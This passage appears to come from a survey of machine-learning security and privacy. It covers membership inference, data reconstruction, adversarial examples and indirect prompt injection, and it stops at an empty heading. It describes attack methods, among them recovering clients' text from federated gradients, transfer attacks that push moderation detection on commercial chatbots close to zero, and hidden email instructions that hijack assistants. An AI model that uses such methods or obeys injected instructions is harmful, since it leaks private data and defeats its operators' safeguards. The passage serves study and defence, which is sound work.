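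*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that infers whether a given dataset was used to train a tokeniser. The attacker trains shadow tokenisers with and without the dataset, finds the tokens that tend to appear only when it is included, and looks for them in the target tokeniser's vocabulary. Against a tokeniser with 200,000 tokens, the attack had an AUC of 0.771. A faster version that trains only one shadow tokeniser reached 0.740.

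Training a tokeniser takes little compute, so the team could test the attack on tokenisers of realistic size, which is rarely possible with language models. The attack applies to whole datasets, such as the posts on a website, and cannot single out one person's record. A positive result shows only that the tokeniser was trained on the dataset. Developers usually take the tokeniser's training text from the language model's pretraining data, but the two may differ.

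### Can an author prove that a model trained on their work?

An author who sues a developer for training on their work needs evidence that will persuade a court. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that membership inference cannot supply it. To show that a test rarely makes false accusations, the author would have to know how often the test flags the work in models that were not trained on it. Measuring this would require retraining the developer's model many times without the work. Outsiders do not know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and could not afford the retraining even if they did.

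Researchers have tried to estimate the false-positive rate from other texts that the model cannot have seen. Zhang and colleagues reply that the model may respond differently to those texts than to the author's work for reasons unrelated to training. Using texts written after the model's cutoff date also brings back the date problem. Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces that problem, but helps only authors who published around that date. Even then, the developer may have collected their website months before the cutoff.

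An author might instead compare the published work with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose the name Harry Potter at random and could equally well have chosen Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne" in the novels' text, because it would have learned the name from reviews, news stories and Wikipedia. Publishing a book changes other text on the web, so a higher probability for the published version than for the drafts doesn't show that the model trained on the book.

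The argument is convincing for a single work that is already public. It does not apply to extraction, which Zhang and colleagues accept as proof that a passage was in the training data when the passage is long and distinctive enough that a model would almost never produce it by chance.

Authors who plan ahead can also use random canaries. A publisher picks one string at random from a set of, say, 1,000 and hides it in the code of a web page before posting it. Later, the publisher ranks all 1,000 strings by the loss the model gives them, as in the exposure test described earlier. If the model never trained on the chosen string, that string is equally likely to take any place, so:

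false-positive rate ≤ k ÷ number of possible strings

where k is the lowest place that counts as a match. If the real string is in the top 10, the chance of a false accusation is at most 1%, and nobody has to retrain anything. The string must be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere.

The test rarely gives false positives, but it may often miss text that was used in training. In the Smart Compose experiment, for example, the rarest canaries left almost no trace. A developer's software may also strip out hidden text. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) tries to make canaries more robust by having them steer the model's choice of topic, and reports an AUC above 0.86 even after complete paraphrasing. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) uses invisible marks and ranks them against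 unused ones. None of these methods helps with text that was published without a canary or mark, such as a book from ten years ago.

Whole-dataset tests pool the weak evidence from many texts. The standard test, dataset inference, combines several membership scores for each text and checks whether the suspect texts score differently on average from similar texts that the author held back. Again, it is hard to find texts that are similar enough. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) randomly divided one blogger's posts into three groups. They fine-tuned a Pythia model on the first group, then tested the second as the suspect texts, with the third as the held-back texts. The result was a false positive for the second group, with p-values of 0.002 or less. Each post had its own subject and vocabulary, and those small differences registered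 as signs of training.

They solve this by training a text generator on the author's work and using its output as the comparison set. To allow for differences between real and generated text, they train one classifier on the text alone and another on the text plus the membership scores. They count the result as evidence of membership only if the second classifier does better. This addresses the blog problem, but the second classifier might still do better if the model being tested was trained only on reviews and quotations of the work.

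Banaei and colleagues' experiment suggests roughly how many texts a carefully planned test would need. With their ideal comparison model, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting training at the usual 5% significance level. With a comparison model that anyone can download, the version of OLMo saved before the last stage of training, the test needed 87 pairs.

The held-back documents were essential because research papers that the team never inserted also became more likely under the new model, by 0.042 nats (a unit of log-probability) per token, since it had trained on similar papers. Inserting a paper added only another 0.023. A publisher could copy the design by writing articles in pairs and flipping a coin to decide which one to post, but it would have to keep dozens of finished articles unpublished. As with verbatim completions, a positive result could not show which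 website the text came from.

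## Reconstructing private data from outputs, weights and updates

Unlike an adversary who tests for membership and already has the record, one who attempts reconstruction tries to recover an approximation of the record, or one private detail in it. A classifier outputs only labels and scores, so the adversary has to work backwards from those, from the model's weights, or from the updates that participants exchange during training.

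### Faces from a recognition model

In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) trained face-recognition models on seven photographs of each of 40 people. In their model inversion attack, an adversary who knows a person's name tries to reconstruct that person's face. The adversary starts with a blank image and repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels that increase the model's confidence that the image shows that person, until the confidence stops rising.

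With the simplest of three models, the search took 1.4 seconds. The team showed the results to paid workers, who had to pick the same person out of five photographs or say that the person was not there. The workers were right about 75% of the time, against just under 20% for guessing. The other two models gave blurrier faces. An adversary with only black-box access can estimate the right changes from many queries. This took about a minute for the simplest model but would have taken 50 to 80 days for the others. When the team rounded the simplest model's confidence scores to the nearest 0.05, the black-box attack no longer produced a recognisable face.

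Shokri and colleagues object that inversion recovers only an average of the features that characterise a class, rather than any specific training image. How much that average reveals depends on what the classes are. If a model sorts scans by disease, inversion produces a typical pneumonia scan, which belongs to no patient. In face recognition, each class is one person, so the average of seven photographs is a likeness of that person. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) allows that inversion could approximate a specific training example in one case, extreme overfitting where that example makes up the whole class.

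Newer attacks search only among realistic faces. The adversary trains an image generator on public photographs, then looks for a generated face that the target model confidently labels as the victim. Several such attacks report success rates above 90%, but the usual judge of success is a second classifier trained on the same private photographs. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, instead asked Google's Gemini 2.0 whether each reconstruction showed the same person as four real photographs:

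| Attack | Private photos | Generator's photos | Success, second classifier | Success, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IFGMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces (artworks) | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| LOMMA | CelebA | CelebA | 90.1% | 79.9% |

When Gemini was used to judge the reconstructions, the success rate stayed below 80% in all 27 set-ups tested. Many reconstructions seem to exploit quirks shared by classifiers trained on the same data. In one test, 89% of the reconstructions that did not look like the victim still fooled the second classifier, compared with 0.9% of random photographs.

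Gemini missed 6% of matching pairs of real photographs, and it may miss more when reconstructions are distorted but a friend of the victim would still recognise them. These errors are unlikely to explain a drop from 91% to 28%, though. A sharp image is weak evidence of leakage by itself, because the generator fills in plausible detail learned from other people's faces.

### Leakage and ordinary inference

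In attribute inference, the adversary knows most of a person's record and wants the rest. An earlier attack by Fredrikson's team used a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin from a patient's age, medical history and genes. The adversary knows the patient's dose and everything in the record except one genetic marker. They try each possible value of the marker in the model and keep the one that best fits the dose, allowing for how common each value is.

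As with the disease gene in the membership inference discussion, this can work even if the patient's record was never in the training data, because a useful model has to capture how the marker affects the dose.

One way to separate leakage from such ordinary inference is to compare the attack's success with and without the person's record:

leakage about person i = P(attack succeeds, when i's record is in the training data) − P(attack succeeds, when it is left out)

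This comparison has the same form as Feldman's definition of memorisation. If an attack is right 80% of the time whether or not the model was trained on a person's record, that record has leaked nothing.

Many published results do not compare attribute inference attacks with imputation, which fills in the missing value from known correlations without using the model. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) makes this comparison for black-box attacks. On census and Texas hospital data, imputation beat three of the attacks and did about as well as a fourth. In those tests, access to the model's outputs added little to what the adversary could already work out.

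Fredrikson and colleagues' experiments with survey data show that a model can leak private data. They used a decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of questions, built from 332 people's answers about how they liked their steak and whether they took risks. The survey also asked whether they had ever cheated on a partner. The service hosting the tree let users download it, along with the number of respondents who had followed each path. An adversary who knew someone's other answers could see which paths matched those answers and how many people had taken each one.

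With those counts, the attack identified 21% of the people who had admitted cheating, with no false positives. Without them, it found the same share, but 14% of its identifications were wrong. When the team trained new trees on half of the respondents, the attack worked far better on that half than on the others, so the tree was revealing information about particular respondents. On a larger survey of 16,127 people, the attack again produced no false positives but found only 0.7% of those who said they had watched pornography in the past year.

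A defence against leakage does not stop people from inferring personal details from general patterns. For the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the published figures. Critics then used census figures to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million North Carolina voters from their names and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate with the protected figures as with the older ones, so the critics suggested that the protection might be inadequate. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) argue that the protection worked as intended, because the link between surname, neighbourhood and ethnicity does not depend on any one person's census form.

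They are right about the census, but their reply does not help a voter who is harmed by a correct guess. Preventing that harm would require limits on who can collect names and addresses or how they use the predictions. No change to the training procedure would be enough.

### Training photographs from image generators

Image generators can output images from their training data. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) took the captions of 350,000 of the most duplicated images in the training data of Stable Diffusion, an open model, and generated 500 pictures from each caption. If many of the 500 were nearly identical, the model was probably reproducing a memorised image, since different starting noise should give different pictures.

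By their strict measure, they extracted 94 of the images, about 0.03% of those they tried, even though they had chosen images that the model was especially likely to have memorised. They also tested Google's Imagen on 500 unusual training images and extracted three. Each of the three had appeared only once in the training data, so an image can leak without being duplicated, although duplication raises the risk.

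These outputs are near-copies of specific photographs, unlike a face made by inversion. The adversary needs the captions or good guesses at them, though for a photograph of a named person, the name may be enough.

### Reconstruction from the weights

If a company publishes the average salary of its ten employees, anyone who knows nine of the salaries can calculate the tenth. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) ask whether the same approach works on a trained model. Their adversary has the model's weights, knows how the developer trained it, and has every training record except one.

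For simple models such as linear and logistic regression, an adversary who has the weights and all but one of the training records can reconstruct the missing record exactly. Each record pulls the weights in some direction, called its gradient, and training is complete when all the gradients add up to zero. The adversary adds up the gradients of the known records, and the missing record's gradient must bring that total to zero. A short calculation then recovers the record from its gradient. The attack works whether or not the model has overfitted, so the usual advice to avoid overfitting offers no protection.

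Neural networks have no such formula, so the team trained another network to do the job:

1. Train thousands of shadow models, each on the known records plus one extra image, a different one each time.
2. Train a second network, the reconstructor, to take a shadow model's weights and output its extra image.
3. Give the reconstructor the weights of the real model. Its output is the guess at the missing image.

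They tried this on small classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and of everyday objects (CIFAR-10). The table gives the average squared error per pixel, so lower is better. The top row is the error from guessing the most similar image the adversary already had.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most similar image already available | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Reconstruction from the weights | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
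| Reconstruction from output scores only | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Reconstruction from the weights, starting weights unknown | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

The reconstructions were closer to the missing image than anything the adversary already had, so the information must have come from the model. On CIFAR-10, training the model on 50,000 other images did not protect the missing one.

The attack's main limitation, shown in the last row, is that it failed completely when the adversary did not know the random weights from which training started. On MNIST, even 5 million shadow models did not help. But a developer who fine-tunes a public model starts from weights that anyone can download, so this protection may be missing where the data is most sensitive.

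Balle and colleagues accept that their adversary is unrealistic. They chose it because any defence that stops it will also stop weaker ones, and they found that even weak differential privacy stopped it. Their classifiers had only about 8,000 and 55,000 weights, and the attack requires training thousands of copies. The experiment shows that a model can hold enough information to reconstruct a single record, but it is weak evidence about the risk to someone whose data is in a large commercial model.

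### What updates reveal in federated learning

Hospitals that aren't allowed to pool their records can still train a model together through federated learning. A central server sends the current model to each participant, or client. Each client calculates how its own data would change the weights and sends back only that update. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model, and starts another round. The records stay at each hospital, but the updates are calculated from them.

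A model with a single layer and one output shows how an update can give away its input. The model computes z = w·x + b, where x is a patient's data, w holds one weight for each item in x, and b is an extra number called the bias. Let L be the loss and let g be the rate at which L changes with z. By the chain rule:

∂L/∂w = g × x and ∂L/∂b = g

so x = (∂L/∂w) ÷ (∂L/∂b), as long as g is not zero

If the patient is 45 years old with a blood pressure of 130, and g is 0.2, the gradient contains 9 for age, 26 for blood pressure and 0.2 for the bias. Anyone who sees the gradient can divide 9 and 26 by 0.2 to recover the patient's age and blood pressure. The same division is the last step of Balle and colleagues' attack on logistic regression.

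Recovering a patient's age is harder when the update combines several patients. If the update also covers a 60-year-old for whom g is 0.3, the age entry becomes 9 + 18 = 27 and the bias entry becomes 0.5. Dividing the age entry by the bias entry then gives 54, which is neither patient's age.

Attacks on larger models need other methods. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), the first attacks started from a made-up input and label and adjusted both until they produced the gradient the adversary had seen. Later attacks also used knowledge of what natural images look like, and more recent ones use image generators. Text is harder to recover because words cannot be adjusted gradually as pixels can, and one wrong token can ruin a name or a number. *TIGER* (2026) warns that the failure of existing attacks on text may understate the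 real risk.

Fine-tuning with LoRA makes the updates sent smaller, but it is not a reliable defence against reconstruction, even though it greatly reduced membership inference in the experiments described earlier. *MineGrad* (2026) reports near-perfect recovery of text from LoRA gradients in a simulation with 100 users, although recovery got worse as the texts got longer. The adversary in that simulation was the server, which saw each user's gradient separately.

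An ordinary client sees only the average, which was long thought to hide individual sentences. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, published in November, recovered up to 80.2% of other clients' sentences word for word from such an average. Their adversary follows the rules and only analyses what every client receives. Comparing the model before and after a round gives the average gradient, and subtracting the adversary's own share leaves everyone else's. The attack then has four steps:

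1. Find which tokens the other clients used. In many models, the gradient for a token's entry in the input table is zero unless the token appeared in the text.
2. Build candidate sentences from those tokens, guided by the gradient and by which sentences the model finds likely.
3. Compute the gradient that each candidate would have produced, and keep the candidate only if that pattern is present in the average.
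4. Subtract the gradients of the confirmed sentences, which makes the remaining ones easier to detect, and repeat.

In one experiment, four clients each trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on 32 extracts from film reviews, each at most 16 tokens long. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 extracts, and repeated subtraction raised the total to 100. On Enron emails, the recovered text included names, phone numbers and a home address.

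The 80.2% figure is a best case. Most tests capped sentences at 8 or 16 tokens. With 512 sentences in the average, recovery fell to about 42%, and with much larger averages it approached zero. The paper's claim of 100% precision, meaning no invented sentences, also fails for longer text. When the limit was 96 tokens, a third of the sentences the attack accepted were wrong.

The full attack also depends on two parts of each layer running in parallel, as they do in Pythia and GPT-J. Many other models, including Mistral 7B, run them one after the other. A reduced version of the attack recovered only 7 of 32 short sentences from Mistral 7B. On GPT-2, the reduced version accepted 57 sentences across all the tests, of which 38 were correct.

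Adding random noise to the gradients stopped the attack at every noise level the team tried, while clipping, which caps the size of the gradients, made no difference. Applying the updates by a different method also reduced recovery to zero, but Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attack designed for that method might still work. The same caution seems sensible for the lowest noise levels. The safest conclusion is that averaging a small number of short texts does not protect them, and that nobody has yet shown that averaging also fails with the long documents and large groups of clients that a real project might involve.

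### Text from embeddings

Systems that search a document store usually keep an embedding of each passage, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things have similar embeddings, so the system can find relevant text by comparing embeddings. Operators may be tempted to treat embeddings as anonymous because nobody can read them directly.

In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a model to turn embeddings back into text. The model guesses the text, then repeatedly embeds its guess, compares the result with the real embedding, and corrects the guess. This recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. The adversary needs the stolen embeddings and the ability to run new text through the same embedding model.

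The recovered text comes from the document store and may never have been in any model's training data, so methods that reduce memorisation during training will not protect it. An operator has to guard the embeddings as carefully as the documents, and when someone asks for a document to be deleted, the operator has to delete its embedding too.

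## Inputs that make a model err or follow an attacker

An adversary can make a model misbehave without recovering anything from it. Tiny changes to a photograph can make an image classifier give the wrong label, and a sentence hidden in an email can make an assistant follow the sender's instructions. Coding models sometimes recommend software that does not exist, and an adversary can then publish malicious software under the recommended name. Ordinary training produces all three weaknesses, whereas a planted trigger requires someone to tamper with the model or its training data.

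### Many small changes that add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes these errors to the nearly linear way models respond to each input value. An image contains thousands of values, so small changes to many of them can add up to a large change in the model's output. Researchers who first built such images for neural networks had suspected a more complicated cause, either overfitting or the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

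A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose an adversary wants to raise the score and may change each value by at most ε. The best choice is to raise every value that has a positive weight by ε and lower every value that has a negative weight by ε. All the changes then push the score the same way:

shift in score = ε × m × n

Here m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, one for each of three colours at each pixel. If the values run from 0 to 1, the average weight has a size of 0.1, and ε is 8/255 (about 0.0314), then:

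0.0314 × 0.1 × 3,072 ≈ 9.6

Image files usually store each value on a scale from 0 to 255, so this is a change of 8 steps, which is hard to see. Yet a shift of 9.6 can take a two-class model from 99% confidence in the right answer to more than 99% confidence in the wrong one.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight in the example had a size of exactly 0.1, random changes of 8/255 would typically shift the score by only about 0.17. A model can therefore work well on grainy photographs and still fail on a carefully altered one.

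Neural networks are not linear overall, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that developers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, treats the network as linear near the image in question. It calculates whether raising each value would increase or decrease the model's loss, then moves every value by ε in the direction that increases it:

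altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

The calculation needs only one pass forward and back through the network. With ε at 0.25, people could still read the altered MNIST digits, but one network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Later measurements contradict the strict version of this explanation. Many networks are made up of linear pieces, and if the explanation were exactly right, an image and its altered version would lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that networks are less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Adding up small changes still explains how an attacker can change a network's output so much while barely changing each pixel, but not why a network would rely on patterns that people cannot see.

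### Real patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the patterns adversarial examples exploit are real and help to predict the label. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that improves its accuracy. A faint texture might separate cats from dogs as well as the shape of the ears does, but an adversary can replace the cat texture with the dog texture without visibly changing the photograph.

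They define a feature as a number f(x) calculated from an image x. In a problem with two classes, where the correct label y is +1 or −1:

- A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero.
- It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the worst allowed change to each image.

A fragile feature meets the first condition but not the second. Standard training does not optimise for the second condition, so it does not stop a classifier from learning fragile features.

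To test whether fragile features really carry information, the team trained classifiers on photographs whose labels looked wrong:

1. Take a photograph from the training set, such as a dog, and choose a new label for it, such as "cat".
2. Change the photograph slightly until a standard classifier labels it "cat". To a person, it still shows a dog.
3. Put the altered photograph in a new training set with the label "cat", and do the same for the other photographs.
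4. Train a new classifier on this set alone, then test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

| Labels in the training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Every class moved to one fixed other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most persuasive because a classifier that learned from visible features would call real dogs cats if every dog in its training set were labelled "cat". The classifier in that row got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from the changes that people cannot see, and those changes must match patterns in ordinary photographs. The result for random labels is slightly less clear, because the researcher Gabriel Goh found that visible features could account for a small part of the accuracy.

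In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training photographs so that they mostly kept the features used by an attack-resistant classifier. Standard training on these photographs produced a classifier with good accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images. The vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the network.

Some adversarial examples do not exploit useful features. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built such examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them adversarial bugs and describes them as blind spots in a particular set of weights.

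The two explanations are compatible, because the linear account explains how small changes can add up to a large effect, while the feature account explains which changes work. If fragile features are the main cause, removing the weakness means giving up information that makes the model more accurate, a trade-off similar to the one in Feldman's theory of memorisation.

### From open models to commercial ones

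An adversarial example built against one model often works on another, which researchers call transfer. This happens because fragile features come from the data, so models trained on similar data are likely to learn many of the same ones.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five types of network on mislabelled photographs that they had altered to mislead one standard network. Adversarial examples made for the original network most often misled the types that had learned the most from these photographs.

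Transfer matters for security because an adversary can prepare an attack privately on an open model and then use it on a closed one. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested such an attack on commercial chatbots that accept images. They prepared it on three open CLIP models, which turn images and captions into embeddings that a program can compare. The attack adjusts an image until its CLIP embeddings resemble those of a very different target image and the target's captions, without querying the chatbots.

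Earlier attacks matched the target only at CLIP's final layer. Nie and colleagues found that several late layers also link images with text, and they matched the target across all of these. They also varied the CLIP models randomly during the search to keep the attack from relying on quirks of one model. Using the same three CLIP models, the new method succeeded 77.1% of the time on ten commercial models, compared with 36.2% and 44.0% for two earlier methods.

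The success rate depends heavily on how much the adversary may change each value:

| Model | Up to 8/255 | Up to 12/255 | Up to 16/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 64.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 40.0% | 63.0% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53.0% | 67.0% | 80.9% |
| Average of six models | 47.7% | 67.3% | 81.4% |

The headline figure of 77.1% comes from the largest limit, which allows twice as much change as in the earlier worked example. The team counted an attack as successful if a language model rated the similarity between the chatbot's descriptions of the altered image and the target above 0.5. This standard is fairly loose, but chance matches seem rare, since two of the weaker attacks succeeded only 2.1% and 0.6% of the time.

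*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples from chatbots used through their ordinary web pages. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all described an altered photograph of a panda as a dog, and referred to elephants when describing an altered photograph of a pizza. These are selected examples, so they show that the attack can work on the finished products but not how often it does.

Attackers can use this method to get banned images past a moderation system. Nie and colleagues asked models whether images contained illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. The attack reduced the share of unsafe images detected from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. Letting a model reason for longer before answering was not a reliable defence. The attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% of the time with high-effort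 reasoning.

### Training on attacked images

The best-known defence, adversarial training, attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise:

average over training examples of [ highest loss L(x + δ, y; θ) for any allowed change δ ]

An attack searches for the worst change inside the brackets, and ordinary training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

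Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on examples from their one-step attack, which reduced its error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead left the error rate between 86% and 91%, as the linear explanation predicts. When the adversarially trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses a stronger attack, projected gradient descent. The attack changes the input in many small steps and, after each one, pulls back any value that has moved beyond the allowed limit. Networks trained against it also resisted a wide range of other attacks, and larger networks did better.

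The main drawback of adversarial training is the computation it requires. An attack with ten steps needs ten forward and backward passes for each image before the usual training pass, so training takes about eleven times as much computation. Testing also takes a lot of computation. To reduce this, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tests models on only a quarter of the test images and cuts the number of attack steps from 100 to 40.

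Defences against altered images have improved slowly on CIFAR-10, given how simple the task is. The most successful defence in *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (2018) classified 44.71% of attacked images correctly when the changes were limited to 8/255. A leaderboard from about 2024, copied into *Initial Query*, a test prompt on Nicholas Carlini's website, puts the best model at 71.07% on attacked images and 93.27% on ordinary ones. Its developers trained it on 50 million extra synthetic images. By June 2026, a larger network by Bartoldson ranked first. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites evidence that accuracy on attacked images has a ceiling near 90%, partly because some altered images also fool people.

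These scores apply only to small changes in pixel values. The same 2025 study cites an attack that can reduce a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10% by shifting an image's colours while keeping its brightness. An attacker who can rotate or recolour an image does not have to stay within the 8/255 limit.

Adversarial training may also make extra reasoning more useful. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra computation when answering protects a model more if the developer has first fine-tuned it, even lightly, on attacked images. This may help explain why reasoning alone did so little against Nie and colleagues' attack.

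### A guaranteed safe distance

A defence that resists known attacks may still fail against better ones. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later broke many published defences. Their method instead provides a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label.

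Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The most common label stays the same for any change to the image smaller than the certified radius R:

R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, it turns 50% into 0, 90% into 1.28 and 10% into −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "panda" and 10% "dog", then R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

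The guarantee works because the noisy copies of an image and those of a slightly changed version overlap. Moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of copies by d. If d is small compared with σ, the two clouds largely coincide, so the classifier must give most of their copies the same labels. In the worst case with two labels, the boundary between them is a flat surface at right angles to the movement, and the share of "panda" labels falls to:

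Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d ÷ σ)

This share stays above half while d is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is again 0.64 in the example. The proof makes no assumptions about the classifier, so the method works with a network of any size. Cohen and colleagues also prove that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues obtained these results:

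| Certified radius | Correct without an attack | Correct with a guarantee | Noise σ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Common attacks move an image much further than the certified distances. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 colour photograph by 8/255 moves it a distance of about 12, which is four times the largest radius in the table. The guarantee holds within the certified radius, but it does not cover attacks as large as those that worked on the commercial chatbots.

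More noise extends the radius but makes the image harder to classify. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), raising the noise level σ from 0.12 to 3.00 on CIFAR-10 increased the average radius of correctly classified images from 0.34 to 1.80 but lowered accuracy. The same study puts the largest possible radius at about 4σ.

The limit arises because the operator can only estimate p_A from a sample. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the operator can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is above about 99.993%, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. The guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and making it reliable requires running the classifier many times for each image.

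### Instructions hidden in data

An adversary may be able to attack a language model with a plain sentence, without any calculations. The doctored CV described earlier is an example of indirect prompt injection, so called because the attacker never uses the system directly. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software weaknesses, ranks prompt injection as the most serious weakness for developers who use language models.

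The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one stream of tokens, so a command in either can affect the result. Software may put labels around the CV to mark it as data, but the labels are also just tokens in the stream.

Several older software faults also involve data that a computer runs as instructions. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) points out that in each of them the computer handles instructions and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. Parameterised queries do this for databases, and some ARM processors do it for memory by tagging each part with its purpose. A language model handles instructions and data in the same way, so engineers have no such separation to enforce.

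David C prefers to compare prompt injection to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. For example, a stranger cannot open a company's files, but an assistant that reads the stranger's email may be able to. If the email gets the assistant to attach a confidential file to its reply, the stranger obtains the file without breaking into anything. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

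The comparison with SQL injection is still useful as a warning about timing. SQL injection is nearly 30 years old, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few had protected them. Safer defaults became common only after a decade of breaches. David C fears that companies will repeat this pattern as they add language models to most of their software.

Besides the training and marking mentioned earlier, developers can scan outside text for suspicious content. Lists of banned phrases are a weak defence because an attacker can reword a command in many ways.

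Even a good filter may not be enough when attempts are cheap. Suppose a defence stops 99% of injected emails and each email has an independent chance of getting through. An adversary who sends 500 emails then has a 99% chance that at least one will work:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

The true figure could be higher, because an adversary can learn from the failures, or lower, because the emails may all fail for the same reason. Success rates on a fixed set of test attacks can't determine which, because the set excludes attacks that someone designs later to beat the defence.

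### Limiting what a deceived model can do

David C advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. At worst, an assistant that can only summarise a web page will produce a false summary, while one that can also read private files and send messages will let the attacker steal those files.

David C recommends limiting the model's actions with a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A model that reads a stranger's email would then lose access to the company's files, because the stranger has no access to them.

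The rule can make an assistant much less useful. To pay an invoice that arrives by email, for example, the assistant has to read the supplier's text and use the company's bank account. David C points to two 2025 papers on safer designs, one by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, and one by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that compares designs for different situations.

One way to handle the invoice is to fix the steps before the assistant reads it:

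1. The user asks the assistant to pay this month's invoice from a certain supplier.
2. The system turns that request into a plan: find the invoice, read the amount, pay the supplier.
3. A model with no access to tools reads the invoice and returns only a number.
4. Ordinary software checks that the number is below a set limit, then pays it to the account already on file.

An instruction hidden in the invoice cannot add a step or change the account. It could still make the model return the wrong amount, so the system also needs the limit. The design works only when the user's request determines the steps. If the user asks the assistant to do whatever an email says, the sender chooses the steps.

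Attackers will probably need several attempts to find wording that works, so David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool use. A series of failed tool calls may be an early sign of an attack. If a company cannot accept the risk that remains after all these measures, David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for the job.

### Software packages that do not exist

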